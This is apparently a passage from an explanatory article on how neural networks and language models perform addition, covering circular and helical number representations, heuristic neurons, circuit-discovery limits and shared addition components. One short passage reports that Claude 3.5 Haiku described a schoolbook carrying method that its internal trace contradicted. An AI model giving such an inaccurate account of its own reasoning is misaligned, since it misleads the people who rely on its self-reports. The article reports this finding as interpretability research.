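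To test for this weakness, Zhong and colleagues restricted each network to one circle at a time. The Pizza network then got only 32.8% of all problems right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs, as the formula predicts. With three circles, which fail on different pairs of inputs, it got 91.4% right, and the Clock network got 100%. On an isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75% of it.

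To predict a network's mistakes, one therefore has to know which general solution it has and how many copies are running, as well as that it has one.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each neuron responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and the answer is where many of these sets overlap. They compare the two to programs that search a network in the same order but store their lists differently.

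Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing the shapes of representations in hundreds of circuits. Much of this disagreement is about how abstractly to describe an algorithm. A more abstract description doesn't remove the blind spots that Zhong and colleagues measured, which matter for predicting errors.

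Sager and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31 with many different learning rules, and every rule that led to grokking produced the circular method rather than the Pizza. The networks spread this method over different numbers of neurons, from the equivalent of about 154 to 254 of the 256 in the first hidden layer.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that grok multiplication modulo a prime also run the Clock, but on exponents. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of the same base number, so one can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier researchers ordered the numbers by size, found signals at every frequency, and concluded that the network's method was messier than the one for addition. Ordering the numbers by exponent reveals a few clean frequencies, so the apparent messiness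 came from the analysis.

### Circles in language models

Circles could help a language model add because parts of a sum wrap around, even though the sum itself does not. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and it returns to 0 after 9. A model could find that digit on a circle with a period of 10, and use a circle with a period of 2 to determine whether the sum is even. Researchers call these circular representations Fourier features.

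Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, provided the first detailed evidence that language models add this way. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260, such as "Put together 15 and 93" (108). It then got 99.7% of new sums right. Using the logit lens, they found that between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the model's answer was rarely exactly right but often within 10. Later components refined this estimate. For example, the MLP in layer 33 favored even numbers.

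Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long periods or the short ones (about 10 or less) from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Periods removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's mistakes also fit the idea that long periods locate the answer approximately and short periods choose among the nearby numbers. Without long periods in the MLPs, the model got the last digit right but was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without short periods in attention, it got the rough size right and was off by less than 6.

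The circles came from the model's original training on text. The same architecture trained on addition from scratch developed no such features and reached 94.4% accuracy, with answers often off by 1. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% when it started with a pretrained model's number representations, which already contained the circles.

But GPT-2-XL had been specially trained for the task, and the evidence for models without that training was less direct. Zhou and colleagues found the same periods in the outputs of GPT-J and of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. They also found that 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, as were all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on their test. A model that got the last digit right and the rough size slightly wrong would produce such errors. But forgetting to carry a ten also produces an error of 10, so the errors alone don't establish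 the mechanism.

Finding a period in a model's representations is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found strong signals at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model it examined, and the same signals in a simple count of how often each number appears in text. People write round numbers more often than others, and any system that reflects those frequencies will show the same pattern.

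To tell a usable feature from such an echo, they trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. They then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from each model's representation of it. The probe scored 85 on the transformer and near 0 on the LSTM, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, even though the LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10. They also proved that a period-10 signal is necessary but not sufficient for the probe to succeed.

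The same study helps explain where the circles come from. Transformers trained only to add three-digit numbers, each a single token, developed different representations depending on the training method and the random starting point. Those trained to add longer numbers, split into several tokens, consistently developed clear circles, because each token of the answer is a sum that wraps around at 1,000. A model like Llama3-8B answers small sums with one token, so those sums don't lead it to develop circles in the same way. It learns them instead from the words and other numbers that appear near each number in text.

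### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, posted in February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B (the successor to Llama3-8B), none of which had special training in arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues had found heuristic neurons in the first two.

The test consisted of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Pythia-6.9B's score is much higher than the 30% that Nikankin and colleagues reported, but they used numbers up to 300, and Kantamneni and Tegmark added an instruction to the prompt that improved performance considerably.

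Inside GPT-J, the representations of numbers had strong signals at periods 2, 5 and 10, and they also changed steadily in one direction as the numbers grew. A point that circles while moving steadily forward traces a helix, like a coiled spring. The researchers therefore modeled a number's representation as

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right]^{\mathsf T}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

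The bracket contains nine values: the number itself and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. The matrix $C$ maps them into the residual stream, which has thousands of dimensions. The period of 100 was chosen partly because it had a strong signal and partly because people count in tens.

The number 27 sits at 7 on the circle of period 10, at 2 on the circle of period 5, and with the odd numbers on the circle of period 2. The number 37 has the same position on all three, so only the circle of period 100 and the line tell the two apart. To add 45 to 27, the model would move five places around the period-10 circle, from 7 past 0 to 2, and 45 places around the period-100 circle, from 27 to 72. Sums above 99 wrap around the period-100 circle too. For 27 + 85, that circle gives 12, and only the line separates 112 from 12.

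To fit the helix, the researchers first compressed the residual stream at each layer to its 100 most variable dimensions, then used linear regression to find the best $C$. They then used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix, since a good fit alone would not show this. In a typical test, the model processes a sum such as 31 + 45, and the researchers replace its state at the first number with the helix formula's output for 27. If the formula captures what the model uses, the logit of 72, the answer to 27 + 45, should rise nearly as much as it does when they insert the model's real state for 27.

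They compared the helix with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most and does not assume a circular structure. Both methods used nine dimensions. The table shows how much each raised the logit of the correct answer at the best layer, for addition and five other tasks in GPT-J.

| Task | Real state | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
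| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a - 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, remainder dropped | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x - a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real state and clearly outperformed PCA. It also worked for numbers left out of the fitting and failed when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers, so a flexible formula alone doesn't explain its success. Removing the helix from the model's state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

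PCA did better on division, multiplication and the equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number representations may have structure that the helix doesn't capture. Their tests used only numbers below 100, and they found that GPT-J represents numbers from 100 up differently. The evidence for the helix is therefore strongest for adding and subtracting small numbers.

A simpler design would place numbers along a line and add their distances from zero. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this with the line they found in GPT-J. The line fit the numbers almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997, but adding along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums up to 100. GPT-J itself got more than 80% of them right. Tiny errors in position are enough to turn 72 into 71 or 73, and the circles with short periods correct them.

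### Four steps in GPT-J

The researchers then traced addition through GPT-J, which has 28 layers, numbered from 0. They chose it because its MLPs are simpler than Llama's. They describe four steps:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own position.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token, where the answer will appear.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
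4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read the sum's helix and raise the logit of the answer.

For the copying step, they found that 20 of the model's attention heads restored about 84% of the effect of all 448. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry the two input helices, five carry the helix of the sum to the output, and four do some of both.

The evidence for the division between steps 3 and 4 comes from measuring how much of each MLP's effect on the answer is direct and how much passes through later layers. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 mostly had indirect effects, and the helix of the sum described their outputs better with each layer. From layer 19 onward, the direct effects grew and the helix described the outputs less well. One would expect this pattern if the earlier MLPs build the sum and the later ones translate it into a token.

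Next, the researchers looked at what individual neurons receive. Using about 1% of the MLP neurons, 4,587 in all, and fixing the rest at their average activity, the model could still complete 80% of the prompts. They modeled the input to each of these neurons as

$$\text{input}(a,b) = \sum_{s \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \Big[\alpha_s s + \sum_{T} \beta_{s,T} \cos\frac{2\pi (s-\delta_{s,T})}{T}\Big]$$

where $s$ stands in turn for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, and $T$ runs over the four periods. The researchers fitted the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ separately for each neuron. The formula thus describes a neuron's input on 10,000 sums with 27 adjustable numbers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the neurons' real inputs with the formula's values, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones.

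The fitted formulas also changed with depth as expected. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 responded mainly to $a$ and $b$ separately, and later neurons mainly to the sum. But the remaining 25% of performance is a substantial gap, which could come from small errors in the fits or from something the neurons do that the helix doesn't describe.

The account also helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. When the model gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. If the model were forgetting to carry, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more. They were not, which is evidence against that explanation. The researchers suspect the readout step instead. GPT-J's final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so when the answer is 72, the numbers 62 and 82 also score highly. The logits also slope downward as numbers get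 larger, which would make 62 a more common error than 82. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the mistakes, so they did not predict them, but it accounts for both the size and the direction of the errors.

### The step that combines the numbers

The most important gap is in step 3. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the inputs to certain MLPs contain the helices of $a$ and $b$ and that the outputs contain the helix of $a+b$. They suspect that these MLPs use the Clock's trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that computation. The helix of $a+b$ shows how the model represents its answer, but not how it computed it. Many narrow rules acting together could, in principle, also produce a vector in the right place on each circle.

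The evidence is weaker for the other two models, where the claim rests on finding the helix of the sum at the last token. In Llama3.1-8B, that helix had less effect on the answer than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama3.1-8B probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design. They also acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods that a model uses together. Models that split numbers into single digits must first assemble the digits.

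Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, partly filled this gap in Llama3.1-8B, where the earlier evidence was weakest. By intervening on the model's state at the last token, they found that the sum appears at the MLP in layer 18. In that MLP, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that write to the part of the state that carries the sum. Setting these to zero lowered accuracy on sums of numbers from 1 to 100 from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that MLP instead lowered accuracy only to 86%.

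The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron switches on and off with its group's period as the sum increases, and it writes to the circle of the same period. The model uses these neurons for plain sums and for questions about hours, months and weekdays. When it works out the time four hours after 18:00, the period-10 neurons push in different directions that add up to one pointing to 2, the last digit of 22, and the period-2 neurons indicate an even number. Removing only the two period-2 neurons shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbors, as one would expect if the small circles sharpen the result.

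Llama's MLP design may suit the Clock algorithm, whose trigonometric identities require products, because each MLP neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. On questions about times and dates, each reading responded to a different number in about 17 of the 28 neurons, which Feucht and colleagues suggest helps the model combine the two numbers. On plain sums, however, both readings responded to both numbers in all 28 neurons. The study identifies which neurons form the sum and shows that they work period by period, but it doesn't establish that they carry out the identities term by term.

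If a model has such a circuit, there is reason to expect the circuit to work on untested sums. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) makes this argument for Llama3.1-8B, provided that the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the answer. Experiments show why this condition is needed. When Feucht and colleagues removed all but the 28 neurons from the layer-18 MLP, most of the new errors came on sums of two large numbers, so the model probably relies on additional neurons for those sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced all four steps in GPT-J, yet it still gets almost one in five two-digit sums wrong.

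## Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts agree on a good deal. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. In both accounts, a few attention heads copy the numbers to the last token, where later MLPs produce the answer, and a small share of the neurons does most of the computation.

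Nikankin and colleagues concluded from this that the models use no robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark saw it as striking evidence that models trained on ordinary text learn complex mathematical algorithms. One team may be wrong, both may be describing the same computation at different levels, or the models may run several mechanisms side by side.

### What would have to be wrong

Both sets of findings are hard to dismiss because they rest on interventions. Removing the neurons whose labels fit a sum makes the model get that sum wrong, and inserting an artificial helix for 27 makes it add as if the prompt contained 27. The conclusions each team drew beyond these results are weaker.

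Nikankin and colleagues contrast Llama3-8B's mistakes with the robustness expected of a genuine algorithm. But a network can run an algorithm on imprecise representations and still make mistakes. The Pizza network described earlier, restricted to one circle, got only about a third of its problems right while following its formula almost exactly. Kantamneni and Tegmark, meanwhile, did not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, so the claim that models use the Clock's trigonometric identities is still a hypothesis.

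The accounts also overlap less than their titles suggest, and their dispute is about addition and subtraction. The evidence for the helix is strongest for adding and subtracting numbers below 100, whereas the heuristics cover all four operations and larger numbers. The helix did worse than a generic statistical summary on multiplication and division, so the bag of heuristics has no strong competing explanation there yet.

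### One computation at two levels

In the earlier example, "226 - 68 =", the rules "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8" leave 158, 168 and 178. Adding the invented rule "between 140 and 165" leaves only 158.

A model with circles could reach the same answer without any of these rules. On the circle of period 10, it starts at 6, the last digit of 226, and moves back eight places, past 0, to 8. On the circle of period 100, it starts at 26 and moves back 68 places to 58. The model needs no separate step for borrowing because the circles wrap around. Many numbers share these positions, including 58, 158 and 258, so the model also needs a rough estimate of the result. Any estimate that is off by less than 50, such as 160, is enough to identify 158.

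| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 140 to 165 | Place on circle of 10 | Place on circle of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 8 | 58 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 8 | 68 |
| 178 | yes | yes | no | 8 | 78 |
| 157 | yes | no | yes | 7 | 57 |
| 58 | no | yes | no | 8 | 58 |

The left half of the table describes the answer by the rules it satisfies, and the right half describes it by its positions. The positions and the rough size determine which rules apply, and enough rules together determine the positions.

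A single neuron could fit both descriptions. The range from 150 to 180 extends 15 either side of 165, and 15 places on a circle of 100 is 54°. A neuron that reads this circle can therefore detect the range by switching on when

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(r-165)}{100} \ge \cos 54^\circ \approx 0.59$$

where $r$ is the result. The condition also holds from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280, but a second input for rough size can exclude those. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for a neuron's input contains exactly these ingredients, a straight line and a set of cosines. A researcher who plots when this neuron fires will see a band and label it "150 to 180". Another who fits curves to its input will find a wave of period 100.

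The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama3.1-8B look like real examples. Judged only by their activity, the two with period 2 would qualify as heuristic neurons for even or odd results, but they also write to a circle. Nikankin and colleagues allow for this reading, because although they call Fourier features "only a partial view" of arithmetic, they describe the heuristics as relying on those features.

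The small networks that add on a circle show that a computation can look very different at two levels, even when nobody doubts that it is general. Zhong and colleagues fed the MLP in a Pizza network every possible input and established from the outputs that it doubles an angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) shows that the MLP's neurons do this together by numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many slices. No single neuron doubles an angle. McCracken and colleagues found neurons in a Pizza network with modulus 59 that respond to numbers about four apart, such as 10, 14 and 18. Someone who saw only a list of these neurons might well call the network a bag of heuristics.

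This interpretation doesn't account for every neuron, however. A neuron that activates for results divisible by 8 would most naturally use a circle of period 8, which the helix lacks. Either the helix is incomplete or some of the heuristics have another source.

### What still separates a bag from an algorithm

If a bag of heuristics covers every case and always ranks the right answer first, it computes subtraction, even if each of its rules is narrow. Even column subtraction depends on a memorized table of single-digit differences, such as 16 - 8 = 8, but it is a unified algorithm because it uses the same small table in every column.

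The two accounts still differ on how a rule comes to cover many inputs. For example, two neurons might both respond to results between 150 and 180. One compares the rough sizes of the two numbers and fires when their difference falls in that range. The other has learned a set of separate input regions, including one where the first number is between 220 and 240 and the second is between 60 and 70. Every subtraction in that region, such as 226 - 68, has a result from 150 to 180.

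On problems like those in training, the two neurons behave identically, and plots of their activity show the same diagonal band. If the model never saw a number in the 700s minus a number in the 500s, the first neuron still fires on 731 - 573, which is also 158, because the comparison works the same way for any two numbers whose sizes the model represents. The second neuron has no patch for that region and does not fire. Rules learned region by region don't determine what happens with new operands, as a shared structure does.

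A model that learns region by region also needs many more patches as the numbers get larger, because doubling the range of both numbers quadruples the number of possible pairs. The circle for the last digit doesn't need to grow, since 1,006 sits at the same place on it as 6.

Researchers can test for this difference directly in small networks, because they decide which problems to leave out of training. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed was trained on 30% of the possible pairs and answered the rest correctly. It is much harder to know which sums a language model saw in training. The indirect evidence is ambiguous. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that fail to fire on some problems their rule should cover, as would happen in a patchwork of heuristics, but a noisy reading of a shared structure could leave similar gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that all three of their models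 perform worse when both numbers are large. The models may have learned less about those sums, or they may represent rough size less precisely as numbers grow.

### Several mechanisms side by side

Beckmann and Queloz argue that models contain a "motley mix of mechanisms". Training rewards correct predictions and places little limit on how many mechanisms a model uses to make them. A model can therefore learn a general circuit for a task and still keep its cruder shortcuts. These mechanisms run in parallel and combine to produce the output, which Beckmann and Queloz compare to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

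Their arithmetic example comes from Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model, adding 36 and 59. One mechanism puts the sum near 92, another determines that it ends in 95, and a third that it ends in 5. The only number ending in 5 within five of 92 is 95, so the first and third mechanisms are enough to determine the sum without the second. But this example fits the two-levels reading just as well. Neither the rough estimate nor the last digit can produce the answer alone, so one could equally call them parts of a single procedure.

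The mix is clearer when two mechanisms can produce different answers to the same question. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on syllogisms in which a circuit processes the logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the content can override it. A model is less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than an equally valid one that apples are fruits.

They also cite an analysis by Merullo and colleagues that looked for the mix across a whole model. It measured how sharply the model's average error rises when its weights change slightly. Changing weights that many inputs share raises the average a lot, while changing weights that only a few inputs need barely affects it. When the researchers removed the less widely shared components, the model largely lost its ability to recite training text and answer factual questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability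 to reason logically and answer questions about a text in its prompt.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that such models do not deserve the trust we would give to a mind that works from a few principles. We can't tell from a model's success on a wide range of problems whether it used principles or shortcuts. Finding a sound circuit doesn't justify that trust either, because other mechanisms may override the circuit on the next problem. They consider the objection that people rely on shortcuts too, and reply that people can notice a shortcut, set it aside and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases.

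The second half of their argument is stronger. A circuit diagram supports predictions only if the circuit keeps determining the output, and the syllogisms show that it may not. But while relying on a few principles can make a model reliable, so can using parallel mechanisms, because one can compensate where another fails. A single flawed procedure has no such backup and fails wherever the flaw matters. The Pizza network became much more accurate with three circles than with one because each circle failed on different inputs.

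For arithmetic, there is little evidence of independent mechanisms. The knockout experiments are evidence against a complete backup that could answer without the heuristic neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one method in an ensemble, and Feucht and colleagues found weak evidence of this. When they overwrote the circles in Llama3.1-8B to encode a different result, they had to scale the new values up tenfold. They suggest that the circles alone may not fully override the computation in later layers.

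Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for several circuits within one task, after first showing that the usual methods can miss them. They mixed additions with a task that involves remembering which object is in which box, and searched Llama3.1-8B for one circuit that handled both. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the boxes, but the circuit for additions alone scored -0.17 on the boxes, worse than no circuit. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show whether a circuit contains one mechanism or two.

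Next, they varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within each of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the other variants. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant, and 86 had only one circuit that did. In the remaining seven pairs, neither circuit worked on the other variant, which is the best evidence of separate mechanisms. None of the seven involved arithmetic.

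Only five of the 136 pairs were arithmetic, all in Llama3.1-8B. Three worked in both directions and two in only one. In one case, a circuit for sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two did not handle sums of three, as one would expect if longer sums use the same mechanism plus something extra. So Rai and colleagues found several circuits within some tasks, but not clearly within addition.

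Their method could also miss a mix of mechanisms that work on the same problem. It treats each MLP layer as one unit, so two groups of neurons in the same layer look like one component. It also sorts problems into groups, which can show that a model handles different problems differently but can't separate two mechanisms that both run on "226 - 68 =".

### Different explanations can pass the same tests

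Even with perfect measurements, researchers might be unable to settle on one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and then that they are not both 1, or it could use two narrow rules, "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1", and output 1 if either applies.

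Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies for explaining the network. The first was to find a circuit and then interpret its parts, much as Nikankin and colleagues did. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. The second was to start with a candidate algorithm and look for it inside the network, which is closer to how Kantamneni and Tegmark approached the Clock. They tried two candidates and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different placements. Every match passed the intervention test, meaning that changing the network's internal state always had the effect the algorithm predicted.

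Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though the improvement leveled off after four tasks.

These results may exaggerate the difficulty for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an interpretation of a neuron has to fit only those four cases, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix had to work across 10,000 sums. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks needs to show why.

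They also call two explanations incompatible only if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or different locations. Labeling individual neurons simplifies the network differently from describing circles in the residual stream, so by this standard the two explanations need not conflict. They would conflict directly if one team claimed that GPT-J's middle MLPs combine the two numbers with trigonometric identities and the other claimed that the same MLPs combine them with separately learned rules.

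The Clock and the Pizza show how misleading a good fit can be. Sager and colleagues generated artificial logits from the Pizza formula and found that the Clock formula explained 81% of their variance. The reverse was also true. The reason lies in the one factor by which the formulas differ, $|\cos(\pi k(a-b)/p)|$. Over all pairs of inputs, its average is $2/\pi$ and the average of its square is 1/2. The Clock formula captures the average and misses only the variation around it, so its share of the variance is

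$$\frac{(2/\pi)^2}{1/2} = \frac{8}{\pi^2} \approx 0.81$$

The Clock formula explained only 57% of the variance in the logits of a real network that had learned modular addition by the standard method. By that measure alone, the artificial Pizza would look more like a Clock than the real network.

Two other measurements distinguished the Clock and Pizza formulas by testing the one point on which they disagree. Adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula explained another 19% of the variance in the artificial Pizza logits, but no more than 0.12% in any real network. In a Pizza network, the score of the right answer should also depend on the difference between the two inputs. Sager and colleagues found that it barely did in their networks.

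Even the Clock and Pizza algorithms may count as one. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the inputs to neurons in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both networks, the inputs for a given frequency formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape expected from the Pizza algorithm. They concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not arise naturally in practice. But the outputs of Clock and Pizza networks differ in how much they depend on the difference between the two input numbers.

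Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare two models without first naming the algorithm either one uses. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they alter parts of each model that don't matter for the task, which produces variants that should still work the same way. They then check whether a model's internal representations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. The score is

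$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Each of the $n$ rounds includes this comparison once for each model, and $s$ counts how often the model's own variant is at least as close. If the two models work the same way, this should happen about half the time, so $s$ is close to $n$ and the score is close to 1. If each model's own variant is always closer, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had written six programs for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, so they knew the right grouping in advance. Different sorting programs scored an average of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting programs. The method detected both the broad resemblance between the sorting programs and their differences in detail.

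The same comparison could be made between Llama3.1-8B and a network known to run the Clock on the same sums, though Sun and Toneva's experiments do not cover arithmetic. The result would still depend on the level of abstraction. Sun and Toneva tie an interpretation to a chosen level because they found that defining equivalence without one leads to absurd results. Two models could then use circles in equivalent ways even if their individual neurons do different things.

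## Whether the same machinery serves other tasks, formats and longer numbers

A model with a general procedure for addition should be able to use it wherever it has to add, whether in an equation, a question about dates or a table of expenses. Narrow rules might work only in the kind of text where the model learned them. Researchers have therefore looked for components that a model uses in more than one task. They have also tested models on longer numbers, where a general procedure should keep working but rules learned on short numbers may fail.

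### One addition feature in many kinds of text

The example of Claude 3.5 adding 36 and 59 comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small commercial model at the time, handles a range of tasks. Single neurons in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLP layers with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognizable pattern. The researchers traced how the features influenced one another on a given prompt, then changed the activity of those features in the original model to check whether the answer changed as expected.

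As described earlier, the model reaches 95 along two paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. On the last-digit path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call features like the 6-and-9 feature "lookup table" features, because the model seems to have memorized the sums of one-digit numbers, as many people have. The 6-and-9 feature is useful for 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

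The same feature is active in text that contains no explicit addition problem. In an academic citation, for example, the model may have to predict the year after the journal name *Polymer* and the volume number 36. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36, so the 6-and-9 feature helps to predict the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. In a table of astronomical observations, the feature is active where the model has to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes.

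The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step, as when it correctly completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote 9 as the answer, but they also activate later features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the form of the expression, favor using the 9 this way.

These results are evidence against the idea that the model has separate rules for equations, citations and tables. But the component it reuses is a narrow rule. The 6-and-9 feature works in different kinds of text but contributes nothing to 7 + 8. The examples are also a favorable selection, since Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also report that the substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly.

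They also asked Claude how it had found the answer to 36 + 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the trace for this conversation showed the same two paths as before. The researchers explain that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic through a separate process. A model's claim that it followed a step-by-step procedure is therefore poor evidence that it did.

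### Six months after August

In Llama3.1-8B, several tasks share a larger part of the calculation. Feucht and colleagues, who found the 28 addition neurons in layer 18, wanted to know how the model answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" It could move six places around a circle of twelve months, much as the small networks described earlier do modular addition. Or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

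At the last token, where the model computes the answer, information about the answer was already present at layer 18. At that layer, the researchers found the same circles as in ordinary sums, with periods such as 10 instead of 12. They could not reliably find a circle of months at this token until layers 22 to 25, even though the model arranges the months in a circle when it processes the word "August".

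To test whether the model really computes 14, they looked for the small part of its internal state that carries the answer in each task (8 or 16 dimensions out of 4,096) and copied it from one task to another. Copying it from "6 + 8 =" into any question about months should make the model answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, the transfers produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, the transfers worked about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

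Copying in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, should have produced 14. The model gave the predicted number in more than 60% of these transfers, counting those where it answered 114 instead of 14, and it never answered with a month. The transfers also produced different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March, so at this depth the model had not yet subtracted 12.

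The model makes most of its mistakes after that point. The table breaks down its accuracy on the three tasks by the size of the sum relative to the length of the cycle (12 months, 7 days or 24 hours).

| Size of the sum | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| One to two cycles | 68% | 88% | 81% |
| Two to three cycles | 31% | 25% | 18% |

For example, the model fails on "twenty months after October", where it has to add 10 and 20 and then convert 30 to June. Feucht and colleagues took month questions that the model had answered wrongly and copied the relevant part of its state into addition problems. The correct sum appeared in 63% of these interventions. In many cases, then, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, which the wrong answers alone would not have shown.

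This is strong evidence for a general component. The same neurons produce a sum in the same form for four tasks, and later layers use it differently. The conversion to a month may be much less general. Feucht and colleagues did not analyze how the model does it, but they found that the model performs poorly when asked directly for a remainder, such as the remainder of a sum divided by 12, and does better on the equivalent month problems. A general procedure for remainders would help with both, so the model may have learned the conversion to months separately, perhaps as a set of stored pairs.

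The results for weekdays are less consistent. The predictions matched the model's answers only if the researchers counted Monday as 5 in one experiment and Saturday as 0 in another, and they do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. The model's accuracy also depends heavily on wording, so although it has a general way to add small numbers, it does not always use it. It answers 81% of the standard questions about months correctly, but only 19% of those that ask which month a pregnant woman will give birth in. Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowers these figures to 37% and 13%.

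### Equations, code and word problems

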